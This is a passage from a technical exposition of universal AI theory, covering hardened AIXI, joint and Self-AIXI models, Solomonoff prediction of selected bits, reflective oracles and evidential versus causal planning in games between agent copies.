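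They suggest that designers might use this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would try to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They concede that an agent looking for a way to die would also be dangerous, and that designing a safe way for it to do so would be hard.

An agent that has to learn its environment also becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives. Suppose a risky environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step, while a safe one produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills it. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment by 0.9. If the two start out equally likely, the odds after 50 steps are about 194 to 1 in favour of the safe one, even if the agent is in the risky one. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky environment,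 and the agent cannot learn from that.

Martin and colleagues prove that if AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of dying from the actions it takes goes to 0 in the long run, whatever the true risk. In the example, only about one agent in 194 is still alive after 50 steps, and that agent is very confident that it will keep surviving.

This confidence doesn't extend to actions that the agent avoids. An agent that never jumps off the cliff gets no evidence about whether the fall would kill it, and can go on believing that it would. Martin and colleagues describe AIXI as learning that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal. Likewise, an agent that starts out expecting the anvil's blow to be fatal can keep that belief indefinitely, but one that expects to survive may drop the anvil and be destroyed before it can learn otherwise.

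### Actions that change on the way

The specialists' example of the damaged circuit assumes that the history lists the actions AIXI chose. A robot might instead log the movements it made. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) discusses a case, suggested by Samuel Alexander, where this difference matters. A robot cleans up the site of a nuclear disaster, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave.

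Suppose cleaning a radioactive room has reward 1 and smashing the equipment there has reward 0, while working in a safe corridor has reward 0.6. Radiation turns the choice to clean into smashing 80 per cent of the time. Entering the room is therefore worth only 0.2 on average, and the robot should stay in the corridor. What it learns from ten visits depends on which actions its history contains:

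| Actions in the history | Ten visits to the room | Forecast reward for choosing to clean |
|---|---|---|
| Movements the robot made | "clean, 1" twice and "smash, 0" eight times | about 1 |
| Actions AIXI chose | "clean, 1" twice and "clean, 0" eight times | about 0.2 |

With a log of movements, AIXI correctly learns that cleaning is good and smashing is bad. It then plans to clean the room next time, expects a reward of about 1, and goes back in. The log records eight acts of smashing, but AIXI does not expect a ninth because ξ never predicts actions. In the two-box puzzle, this kept the agent from mistaking its own choice for an expert's, but here it keeps the robot from noticing that it does not do what it intends.

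Wyeth and Hutter devised a variant of AIXI that corrects this. Wyeth first presented it as an "off-policy" version, meaning one that specifies what to do after a history containing actions that AIXI would not have chosen. Wyeth now calls it "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation. The variant ignores the logged actions. It works out what AIXI would have chosen at the first step, uses that choice and the first percept to work out the second choice, and continues up to the present. It then plans from the history of these recomputed choices and the actual percepts. The second row of the table shows the result for the cleaning robot.

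The method works because it moves the corruption into the environment. Let f(a′|a) be the probability that the choice a comes out as the movement a′, and let μ(e‖a′) be the probability of the percept e after that movement. For a single step, the environment that the agent has to learn is

μ_f(e‖a) = Σ over a′ of f(a′|a) · μ(e‖a′).

In the radioactive room, the probability of reward 1 after choosing to clean is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The same construction works over many steps, even if the corruption depends on earlier movements and percepts. A hardened agent whose actions are corrupted in μ receives percepts with the same probabilities as an ordinary AIXI whose actions always arrive intact in μ_f. If a program can compute both μ and f, then μ_f is in AIXI's class. This supports the specialists' claim about damaged circuits, provided the agent plans from its choices, not its movements.

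It also suggests a way to teach a robot to avoid anvils. Engineers could briefly disturb the robot's computer, without lasting damage, while its camera records its arm. The recomputed choices and the arm's movements would then disagree in ways that depend on the physics of the computer. Programs that include this physics would gain weight, and would also imply that crushing the computer disrupts every later movement. The robot would then have a reason to keep anvils away from its computer, even though no hypothesis identifies that computer as the source of its choices.

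This argument is informal, and it assumes that the agent can always recompute its past choices correctly. In a real robot, the same damaged hardware would have to do the recomputing. The robot would also use an approximation of AIXI, which might improve as the robot gained computing power. The robot's earlier, poorer choices could then look like corrupted ones, and it might conclude that more computing power reduces corruption. Nobody has proved whether it would reach that conclusion.

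Another remedy is for the agent to predict its own future actions, which requires a joint model of actions and percepts. After enough visits, such a robot would expect to smash the equipment and would stay out of the room. But Wyeth gives an example in which self-prediction leads to a worse choice. An agent wants to reach another island and swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 1, staying put 0.6 and drowning 0. AIXI assumes it will make the best choice once it is in the water, so it jumps. An agent that gives itself only an even chance of choosing to swim values the jump at 0.5, so it stays on the shore and never learns that it would have swum.

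## Predicting actions and percepts together

AIXI's environment mixture ξ never predicts an action, which is why the cleaning robot kept going back into the radioactive room. A joint model predicts actions as well as percepts. The most direct way to build one is to apply Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole history, treating the agent's actions as more data. Theorists had mostly assumed that an agent with such a model would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no existing proof, so they tried to prove it. Their results depend on whether the forecast probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, a technical choice that usually makes no difference.

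### The universal joint model

Let h be the history up to the previous step. The universal joint model is

J(h) = Σ wᵢνᵢ(h),

where the νᵢ are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures over alternating strings of actions and percepts. This is M again, except that every other symbol is an action. The programs behind it read no input and print both halves of the history. To forecast the percept e after the action a, we divide:

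J(e | h a) = J(h a e) / J(h a).

The result is a weighted average of the hypotheses' own forecasts, in which hypothesis i has the weight

wᵢ(h a) = wᵢ · νᵢ(h a) / J(h a) = wᵢ(h) · νᵢ(a | h) / J(a | h).

The last fraction is the factor by which the action changes a hypothesis's weight. If a hypothesis gave the action twice the average probability, its weight doubles before any percept arrives. The same step raised "wired" from 0.5 to 0.98 when the agent set the lamp's switch against the dial. Wyeth and Hutter say that J encodes a kind of evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world.

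The effect disappears if whatever drives the actions is independent of whatever drives the percepts. Suppose every hypothesis pairs a policy π with an environment ν, and its prior weight is the product of a weight for π and a weight for ν. The mixture then splits into two factors:

Σ w(π)w(ν) · π(a‖e)ν(e‖a) = [Σ w(π)π(a‖e)] · [Σ w(ν)ν(e‖a)].

The first factor cancels in the division, so the percept forecasts are the same as ξ's. J includes all these pairs, but also hypotheses in which one hidden fact governs both actions and percepts, such as one where the presser follows the dial only if the timer controls the lamp.

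Wyeth and Hutter define "joint AIXI" as the agent that puts J's percept forecasts into AIXI's planning formula. The formula still maximizes over the agent's actions at every later step, so it doesn't use J's forecasts of those actions. A joint AIXI robot would therefore still expect to clean the radioactive room, even with a log of its movements. A related agent, Self-AIXI, plans only one step ahead and uses a model of its own policy to predict its later actions.

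### Actions outside the hypothesis class

If the environment is computable and the agent follows a computable policy, which may include coin tosses, the whole history has a computable source. Solomonoff's theorem then applies to J, which learns to predict both actions and percepts. But joint AIXI chooses actions by comparing expected rewards under J, and no program can compute those. The process that produces the history, which includes joint AIXI's own choices, may therefore not be among J's hypotheses, in which case J is said to lack a grain of truth.

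This caused no problem in ξ, which does not have to predict actions, but in J every action changes the weights of the hypotheses and therefore the forecasts of percepts. One fix uses reflective oracles to enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the agent's own policy. Wyeth and Hutter instead leave J unchanged, allow an adversary to choose the actions, and require J to predict only the percepts.

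### An environment that echoes the action

Their test case is a simple environment with two actions, 0 and 1, where the percept always equals the action just taken. ξ learns this quickly, because a short program can read each action and print it back.

For J, the question is whether M can learn that every second bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, when the other bits are arbitrary. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) addressed this problem in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, years after Hutter had posed it and experts had failed to solve it. They remarked that any child would soon spot the pattern, but proved that on some sequences the probability M assigns to the repeated bit does not converge to 1. Wyeth and Hutter obtain their results as easy corollaries by treating the arbitrary bits as actions and the repeated bits as percepts.

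The proof builds a list of actions after which M expects silence:

1. Choose a number n, start with an empty list, and run a program that approximates M from below.
2. Whenever the approximation gives the list followed by 0, or the list followed by 1, a probability above 2^−n, add the other symbol to the list.
3. Each addition turns away from more than 2^−n of probability, so there can be fewer than 2^n additions. After the last one, neither continuation ever rises above 2^−n.

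The procedure has no way to detect that it has made its last addition, so it keeps searching forever and prints nothing more. But it is a program that needs only n as input. If n is 100, specifying it takes about 13 bits, plus a constant. The finished list therefore has a probability of roughly 2^−13, up to a constant factor, while its two continuations together have at most 2^−99. Given the finished list, M assigns almost all of the probability to nothing coming next. Lattimore and colleagues join such lists, with more and more extreme values, into one infinite sequence.

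Suppose that an agent in the echo environment takes these actions. A program can print the history by echoing each action at once, or by holding back each echo until it has found the next action. The two versions are about equally long. At the end of a list, the first prints the final echo and the second prints nothing. If they had equal weight and outweighed all other programs, J would give the correct percept a probability of 1/2 and leave the other 1/2 unassigned. The real proportions depend on the universal machine, but the missing share repeatedly returns to at least some fixed positive size.

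In J, the hypothesis that best describes this environment tosses a coin for each action and then echoes it, so it gives any list of 1,000 actions a probability of 2^−1000. A short program that prints the same list and stops can easily outweigh it, even though the coin-tossing hypothesis has predicted every percept perfectly.

J does not come to expect the wrong percept. Lattimore and colleagues note that the probability it gives the correct symbol always stays above some positive number. The lost probability matters more to an agent that interprets it as death, as Martin and colleagues do. Such an agent would repeatedly assign a substantial probability to dying, in an environment that only repeats its actions.

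Wyeth and Hutter also conclude that J's percept forecasts do not dominate ξ. Along this sequence, infinitely many of the probabilities J gives to the correct percepts are below some fixed number less than 1, so their product falls to 0. Under ξ, the joint probability of the same percepts never falls below the weight of the echo program, which is fixed and positive. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that ξ does not dominate J's forecasts either, because conditioning on actions should sometimes help prediction.

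Some versions of J may avoid the failure. Lattimore and colleagues define M as a sum over programs, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, consider all the universal distributions that agree with M up to a constant factor. They think the failure occurs for some of these but not all.

### Rescaling the forecasts

Since the problem is lost probability, an obvious remedy is to apply Solomonoff's rescaling to J's forecasts at each step. In the two-program example, this would raise the forecast of the correct echo from 1/2 to 1. Lattimore and colleagues prove that if a computable rule fixes some of the symbols in a sequence, the rescaled forecasts of those symbols converge to 1, however an adversary chooses the others. Wyeth and Hutter use this theorem to show that, with rescaling, J learns to predict any deterministic environment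 in its class, whatever the agent does, provided the percepts never stop.

The proof compares the programs that print the correct next percept with those that print a wrong one. Because the rule is computable, we can recognise the first wrong percept and cut the program off there, which gives a program that prints one finite string and halts. As the string grows, such programs make up a vanishing share of the weight of all programs that print it. The silent search procedure is not one of these halting programs, because it would have to determine that its list was complete before ending it with a wrong echo.

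The claim about the vanishing share came from an unpublished result that four mathematicians had shared privately with Hutter. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, but they give a different proof of convergence, for a slightly narrower class of rules, and measure its speed. Let εₜ be the rescaled probability of the wrong percept at step t. They prove that the sum of the squares of εₜ is always finite, so εₜ goes to 0. The sum of the εₜ can be infinite. For some sequences of actions, the total after N steps is at least of the order of log N / log log N for infinitely many N. The total never grows much faster than the square of log N.

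An environment mixture like ξ does better, because its total error is at most 0.69 times the length of the environment's program, plus a constant, for every sequence of actions. The difference matters for long-term forecasts. Along the bad sequences, the rescaled J gives the next echo an ever higher probability, but if we supply the actions one at a time and multiply the forecasts, the probability that the echo never fails is 0 at every step. Under ξ, the same probability approaches 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov compare the rescaled J's behavior to that of someone who receives daily messages from an unexplained black box and might become convinced that the sun will one day fail to rise, without ever worrying that it will fail to rise tomorrow.

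These failures occur only with very unusual sequences of actions. An agent with a computable policy, even one that involves chance, takes such a sequence with probability 0. Joint AIXI's policy is not computable, but nobody has shown that it would ever take these actions, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it learns to behave well in ordinary environments. The positive result also has a serious gap, because it covers only deterministic environments. For example, nobody has proved that the rescaled J learns that a switch works with probability 0.9 when the actions are arbitrary. Lattimore and colleagues listed this as an open problem in 2011, and Wyeth and Hutter think a positive answer is unlikely.

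### Ortega's mixture

Ortega also starts from a universal mixture over whole histories, but the agent does not count its own actions as evidence for the hypotheses that predicted them. After a history h of t steps, the weight of hypothesis p is

w(p | h) ∝ w(p) · νₚ(e₁ | a₁) · νₚ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · νₚ(eₜ | a₁e₁…aₜ).

Ortega calls this the intervention posterior. As in the two-box puzzle, the update leaves out the probability of each action, so choosing an action changes no weight. The forecast of the next percept is

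P(e | h, do(a)) = Σ w(p | h) · νₚ(e | h a).

This solves the echo problem. The coin-tossing hypothesis predicts every echo with certainty and no longer pays for the actions. If its prior weight is 2^−20, the forecasts of the correct percepts can never multiply to less than 2^−20, so at most 20 of them can be 1/2 or lower, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter had described the same weighting in an aside a year earlier. They showed that over the full list of semimeasures its forecasts dominate both J's and ξ's, because the list includes J itself and also ξ combined with any computable policy. (Ortega's list is a little shorter, since a program must be able to approximate each one-step forecast from below.)

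Ortega's rule prevents an action from shifting weight between programs, but a single program still conditions on a chosen action as if it had been observed. For example, a program can toss a coin to choose between "wired" and "timer", and then simulate the presser accordingly. After a setting against the dial, it still gives a lit lamp a probability of 98 per cent. Only percepts can correct this mistake. If the lamp stays dark, the program loses weight because it gave that outcome a probability of 2 per cent.

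The agent chooses actions with the same mixture:

P(a | h) = Σ w(p | h) · νₚ(a | h).

In practice, the agent can draw one hypothesis at random according to the weights and take an action from that hypothesis's forecast. If hypotheses with 70 per cent of the weight predict a press and the rest predict a wait, the agent presses with probability 0.7. The agent has no reward to maximise. Ortega sees it as continuing a pattern, and sees maximising reward as one pattern it could learn.

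Two hypotheses may then agree about every percept but predict different actions. The agent's own actions are not evidence, so nothing it perceives could favour one hypothesis over the other. Ortega addresses this by letting the world sometimes write the action. In a lesson, for example, the world writes a question, and then a coin toss decides whether the world or the learner writes the answer. When the world writes it, the answer is a percept and counts as evidence. When the learner writes it, the target is the answer the world would have written.

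The distance between the learner and the target is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Dₜ, the average of ln(target's probability / learner's probability) over answers drawn from the target. Suppose the learner's probability of having to answer is always at most ρ. Ortega proves that

D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + … ≤ ρ/(1 − ρ) · ln(1/w(μ))

in expectation, where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true world. The proof has two steps:

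1. On questions that the world answers, dominance limits the total expected divergence to ln(1/w(μ)), as in Solomonoff's theorem.
2. Given what the learner has seen, the coin toss is independent of what the answer would be. The expected divergence on the learner's questions is therefore at most ρ/(1 − ρ) times the divergence on the world's.

If w(μ) is 2^−100 and the learner answers a quarter of the questions, the bound is 69.3/3, or about 23. When each question has one correct answer, the same bound applies to the expected number of wrong answers over an infinite lesson. If the learner has to answer nine questions in ten, the bound rises to about 624, because the learner sees fewer examples.

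The argument depends on the coin toss. Its second step fails if the teacher saves the hard questions for the learner. It also fails if any cue tells the learner, before it answers, whose turn it is, because a hypothesis could then predict one kind of answer for the world's turns and another for the learner's. Even when the conditions hold, the bound limits only how far the learner departs from its examples. Ortega states that it guarantees neither high reward nor safe consequences.

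### Three ways to plan with a joint model

An agent that wants to maximise utility has to decide how far its choices count as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, compare three answers. They give the agent a joint model with a hidden state s, which can influence both actions and percepts. The model must give every available action a positive probability, since otherwise the agent could not condition on it. The three planners differ in the probability they assign to s when they forecast the next percept:

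| Way of planning | Probability of the hidden state |
|---|---|
| Causal | P(s \| h), given the history alone |
| Action-evidential | P(s \| h, a), given also the next action |
| Policy-evidential | P(s \| h, π), given also the whole plan π for the rest of the agent's life |

Planning with J's forecasts is action-evidential. There is only one causal version, because setting future actions by hand adds no evidence about the present.

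One example concerns a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half the population has it. A doctor can cure it for a fee of 4, and an infected person who skips the doctor falls ill and loses 10. People who skip the doctor then meet a kitten with probability 0.2 if they are infected and 1 if they are healthy. Petting the kitten is worth 1. In the agent's model, infected people pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Petting doesn't cause the infection.

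If the agent skips the doctor, it has a 0.4 probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten and a 0.6 probability of meeting one. If it meets one, the probability that it is infected is 1/6. The causal planner would pet the kitten, since this adds 1 to its utility and changes nothing else. For the action-evidential planner, petting would raise the probability of infection to 4/9 and refusing would lower it to 1/21, so this planner would refuse. Before the kitten appears, however, neither planner has evidence from that choice, and both prefer to pay the doctor.

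When the policy-evidential planner evaluates the plan "skip the doctor, refuse the kitten", it counts the refusal as evidence in advance. In the model, after skipping the doctor, infected people refuse the kitten with probability 0.44 and healthy people with probability 0.8. Conditioning on the plan therefore lowers the probability of infection from 0.5 to 0.44/1.24, or about 0.35, and the doctor no longer seems worth the fee.

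| Way of planning | Value of skipping the doctor | Value of seeing the doctor | Decision | If it met a kitten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | −4.40 | −4 | doctor | pet |
| Action-evidential | −4.29 | −4 | doctor | refuse |
| Policy-evidential | −3.55 | −4 | no doctor | refuse |

The last row depends on an odd detail of the model, which makes people who fall ill without meeting a kitten give a second yes-or-no answer anyway, with even odds and no effect. This makes the figure for infected people 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44. Without that answer, the figure would be 0.84, the plan would be slight evidence of infection, and skipping the doctor would be worth −5.12. The policy-evidential planner would then see the doctor too. If the fee were 5, it would be the only one of the three planners to do so. The planners do differ, but the example only weakly supports the intuitive idea that an agent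 can reassure itself by planning to refuse kittens.

Everitt and colleagues judge the planners by how much utility they get. The evidential planners lose utility by refusing the kitten. The causal planner loses utility in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave behind the thousand dollars beside it. The causal planner takes both the box and the thousand dollars, and usually finds the box empty. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither approach is the final answer.

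Their causal planner is also less strict than Ortega's rule. It ignores the evidence in the action it is about to take, but treats past actions like any other part of the history. On the evening the agent sets the switch against the dial, this planner would keep the probability of "wired" at 0.5. By the next evening it would raise that to 0.98, even if it had not looked at the lamp.

Causal planning also requires more than a distribution over histories. Everitt and colleagues point out that we can rewrite any model with several hidden states as a model with only one, by treating the uncertainty about the state as ordinary chance. Every history keeps its probability, so the evidential planners choose as before. But the causal planner now has no uncertainty about the hidden state for its action to be evidence about, so it chooses as the action-evidential planner does. Two causal planners with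 the same J can therefore disagree about what an action would do if they divide J into hypotheses differently. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for making the division.

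## Models that contain the predictor

M's hypotheses leave out worlds that react to M's own forecasts, and J's may leave out the choices of the agent that uses J. Adding the missing hypothesis does not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes two agents that each keep a list of policies the other might follow. If agent 1's best policy is missing from agent 2's list, we can add it. But this changes agent 2's forecasts, and perhaps its best policy, which may then be missing from agent 1's list. Adding that policy can change agent 1's best policy again. The agents need a list that already contains the best policies of agents that use it.

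*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small list of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every policy on the list cooperates until a fixed step or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever weights a player gives these policies, its best reply is also on the list. This is no longer true if we add "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

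The agents also can't just run each other's programs. Each simulation would contain a simulation of the other agent, and neither would ever finish.

### A machine that does the opposite of its forecast

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid this regress with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does machine T print 1 with probability greater than p?", and T may consult the same oracle while it runs. If T always prints 0 or 1, the rules are:

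- If the probability is above p, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is below p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random, with any odds.

Now let T ask whether it will itself print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite, printing 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, T prints 1 with probability 1 − q:

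| Probability of a yes | Probability that T prints 1 | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | always no |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | always yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any mixture of yes and no |

Only the last row is consistent, so the oracle must answer yes or no with probability 1/2 each. T then behaves like a fair coin, and 1/2 is a correct forecast of its output. If T queried the oracle about 0.7 instead, the oracle would answer yes with probability 0.3, and T would print 1 with probability 0.7.

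The contrary source had no accurate forecast because its output jumped from 1 to 0 at a forecast of 1/2. T's output also jumps, but in response to the oracle's yes-or-no answer instead of the forecast. When the oracle randomises at the threshold, T's probability of printing 1 can take any value between 0 and 1, including 1/2, which the contrary source skipped.

The rules sometimes allow several answers. If T prints 1 after a yes and 0 after a no, the oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or give each answer half the time. This resembles the case of the housekeeper who lit the lamp with whatever probability the observer had forecast. So there are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers about the same machine.

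The oracle also handles machines that sometimes print nothing. Suppose a machine prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, require its answers to switch at a single point in between, say 0.4. A predictor can find this point by asking about 1/2, then 1/4, then 3/8, and so on. It then treats the machine as printing 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. These probabilities sum to 1, so silent programs don't spoil the predictor's forecasts as they did J's.

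### Computing an oracle in the limit

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, but their proof did not show how to construct one. Leike and colleagues found a program whose guesses converge to the answers of a reflective oracle. At stage k, it proposes answer probabilities for the first k questions, to a precision of 2^−k. It runs the machines in those questions for k steps and rejects any proposal that already breaks the rules for a reflective oracle. If it cannot extend a proposal, it revises an earlier one. There are finitely many proposals at each stage, so the guesses eventually settle, but we can't tell from a guess whether it will change again.

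This also shows that a reflective oracle cannot decide which programs halt. If it could, a machine could use it to work out the oracle's answer about that same machine and then do the opposite with certainty, which cannot happen with any reflective oracle.

### Agents that model one another

Leike and colleagues fix one reflective oracle. Their hypotheses are all the machines that can consult it while reading actions and printing percepts. A machine with the same oracle can compute the forecasts of a mixture of these hypotheses, once the oracle has filled in any missing probability, so the predictor that uses this mixture is one of its own hypotheses. This predictor is different from M, but like M it dominates everything in its class.

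The best policy has to be in the class too. An agent with two actions can't always choose between them by estimating their values, because no finite precision is enough to establish that two values are equal. Leike and colleagues use a machine that prints 1 with probability (V₁ − V₂ + 1)/2, where V₁ and V₂ are the values of the first and second actions on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If the values are 0.8 and 0.5, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the probability is 1/2, so the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal.

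In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the coins match, and player 2 gets 1 if they differ. If player 2 showed heads with probability 0.6, player 1's expected payoff would be 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails, so the oracle would have to make player 1 always show heads. Player 2 would then always show tails, which contradicts the 0.6. The oracle's answers are consistent only if they make both players choose with even odds. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that such agents play a Nash equilibrium when they know the game and each other's programs, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

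Agents that don't know each other's policies at first have to learn them. In 1993, game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players of a repeated game eventually play almost like a Nash equilibrium if each plans optimally and gives some weight to what the others really do. They left open how to find a large class of policies that meets both conditions. The class of policies that consult a reflective oracle meets them and contains every computable policy. Wyeth and colleagues give the full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's setting, and say the 2016 paper had not formulated or proved this result correctly.

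Players whose priors contain a grain of truth can still fail to play best replies if they don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two rounds in three, but could win every round by always showing heads. Player 2 could double its winnings by always showing tails. Both continue as before because their dogmatic priors lead them to expect permanent punishment for any change. Thompson sampling solves this problem. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. If all players do this, the probability that each is within any chosen margin of its best reply approaches 1.

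Earlier theorems had suggested that no rich class could have the grain-of-truth property. John Nachbar's theorem assumes that for each random policy, the class contains a deterministic policy whose every action has at least some fixed probability under the random one. The oracle class breaks this condition because it contains a policy that at step t consults the oracle about the t-th machine and does the opposite, so it differs from every deterministic policy in the class at some step. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved another impossibility result by adding small random amounts to the payoffs, which makes exact ties almost impossible. Wyeth and colleagues reply that arbitrary real payoffs are outside their class, and that the oracle can adjust the players' forecasts enough to make two values exactly equal. The equilibrium in matching pennies depends on ties produced this way.

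### Self-AIXI

So far, an agent has forecast other agents while planning its own actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent that also forecasts its own later actions. This agent, Self-AIXI, keeps the environment mixture ξ and adds a mixture ζ over policies, which it updates on the actions it takes. It chooses the action a that maximises

Q(h, a) = the expected total reward after history h and action a, if ξ gives the percepts and ζ gives all later actions.

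Self-AIXI's formula maximizes only over the present action, whereas AIXI's also maximizes over the action at every future step. In the dark room with two evenings left, AIXI pressed the switch because this was worth 1.3, compared with 1.2 for lighting a candle. Suppose Self-AIXI gives itself a probability s of making the better choice on the second evening. Pressing the switch first is then worth 0.8 + 0.5s, and lighting the candle first is worth 1.1 + 0.1s. At s = 1/2 the values are 1.05 and 1.15, so the agent lights the candle. It presses the switch only if s is above 3/4, because finding out whether the switch works is useful only if the agent then uses the information.

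As an agent keeps choosing well, ζ assigns a higher probability to the agent continuing to do so. Catt and colleagues therefore predicted that learning would replace planning, and proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's. In their experiments, a computable approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed a computable approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

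The proof needed two further assumptions. The first was that Self-AIXI's own policy is in the class that ζ covers. Catt and colleagues did not construct such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues later constructed one with a reflective oracle, which again breaks ties at random. The second assumption, "sensible off-policy", was that the agent does not fall much further short of the best possible plan after actions it avoids than after actions it takes. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds except in unusual cases.

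Wyeth thinks this essentially assumes the conclusion. In the "sink or swim" example, the agent is a good swimmer but stays on the shore because it thinks it might choose to sink. With the assumption, the agent in effect already knows that it would swim, although it has never been in the water.

Good choices elsewhere would not necessarily remove the doubt. They support "I always choose well" and "I choose well on land and sink in water" equally, so the odds between the two hypotheses stay the same.

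### Universes that include the agent

Self-AIXI learns about itself and its environment separately, so its actions are not evidence about its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the two in a single mixture over universes. A universe here assigns probabilities to whole histories and describes the agent together with everything it interacts with, including other agents. The mixture has the same form as J, and every action and percept changes its weights.

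If the mixture contains the true universe, its forecasts of the entire future converge to the true probabilities. The agent's choices depend on the mixture, so its hypothesis class must again contain the agent that uses the mixture. This can be arranged with either reflective oracles or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use to make their predictions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that such a predictor exists.

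When a universe contains similar agents, such as two copies of the same program, beliefs about the agent become coupled to beliefs about its surroundings. A prior that favours short programs gives such universes significant weight, because a program can describe an agent once and use the description twice. Suppose the agent takes 100 bits to describe and the instruction to copy it takes 5. A universe with two copies then has weight 2^−105. Universes whose programs describe the second agent separately have a total weight of at most 2^−100, since the weights of all possible second agents sum to at most 1. The prior probability that the second agent is a copy is therefore at least about 3 per cent, whereas an agent drawn independently would match the first with a probability of only 2^−100. The general theorem is that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about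 its environment.

The agent chooses an action by conditioning on each option, as Everitt and colleagues' action-evidential planner does. This requires every action to have positive probability, and including one universe of random coin tosses is enough to ensure that.

### The dilemma between copies

Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once, with these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
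|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

The agent is 90 per cent sure that the other player is an exact copy of it that will make the same move. If not, the other player is a stranger who cooperates half the time. Before choosing, the agent considers its own two moves equally likely, so the probability that the other player cooperates is also 1/2.

A causal agent holds this probability fixed whichever move it considers. An evidential agent takes its own move as evidence about the copy's move:

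| Agent | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 | defect |
| Evidential | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 2.85 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 | cooperate |

The causal agent would defect whatever probability it started with, because defecting adds 2 to its payoff if the other player cooperates and 1 if not. The evidential agent cooperates if the probability of a copy is above 3/7 (about 43 per cent). Two causal copies get 1 each, and two evidential copies get 3 each. The agents in Fallenstein and colleagues' construction are causal, so they would defect even though they share an oracle.

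The payoffs favour the evidential agent, but Everitt and colleagues' evidential planner lost utility by refusing to pet a kitten that could not have harmed it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends the evidential choice by arguing that similarity between agents is real information. It also notes that current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow for interventions.

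Nash equilibria cannot describe this kind of cooperation, because they assume that the other players' policies stay fixed when one player changes theirs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore proposes two other kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about its similarity to others. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response given the actual similarities between agents. Agents with a grain of truth provably come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but reaching an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions.

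Suppose two agents are copies of each other and play repeatedly, caring only about the current round. Each thinks it 25 per cent likely that the other is a copy and 75 per cent likely that the other always defects. Cooperating is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and defecting is worth 1, so both defect. Both hypotheses predicted defection, so the agents' weights on them stay the same, and the agents keep defecting with perfectly accurate forecasts. This is a subjective embedded equilibrium but not an embedded equilibrium, because two agents who knew they were copies would cooperate.

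### Trusting one's later self

In July 2025 Wyeth independently proposed a similar agent, "self-reflective AIXI". It uses a universal mixture over whole histories, built from machines that share a reflective oracle. Like Self-AIXI, it maximises only over the present action and forecasts the rest. It can therefore learn to avoid the radioactive room, but it assumes that it controls its present action. Suppose a faulty circuit always swaps left and right. When self-reflective AIXI wants to move left, it will still choose left and the robot will move right, whereas Hardened AIXI would learn to choose right.

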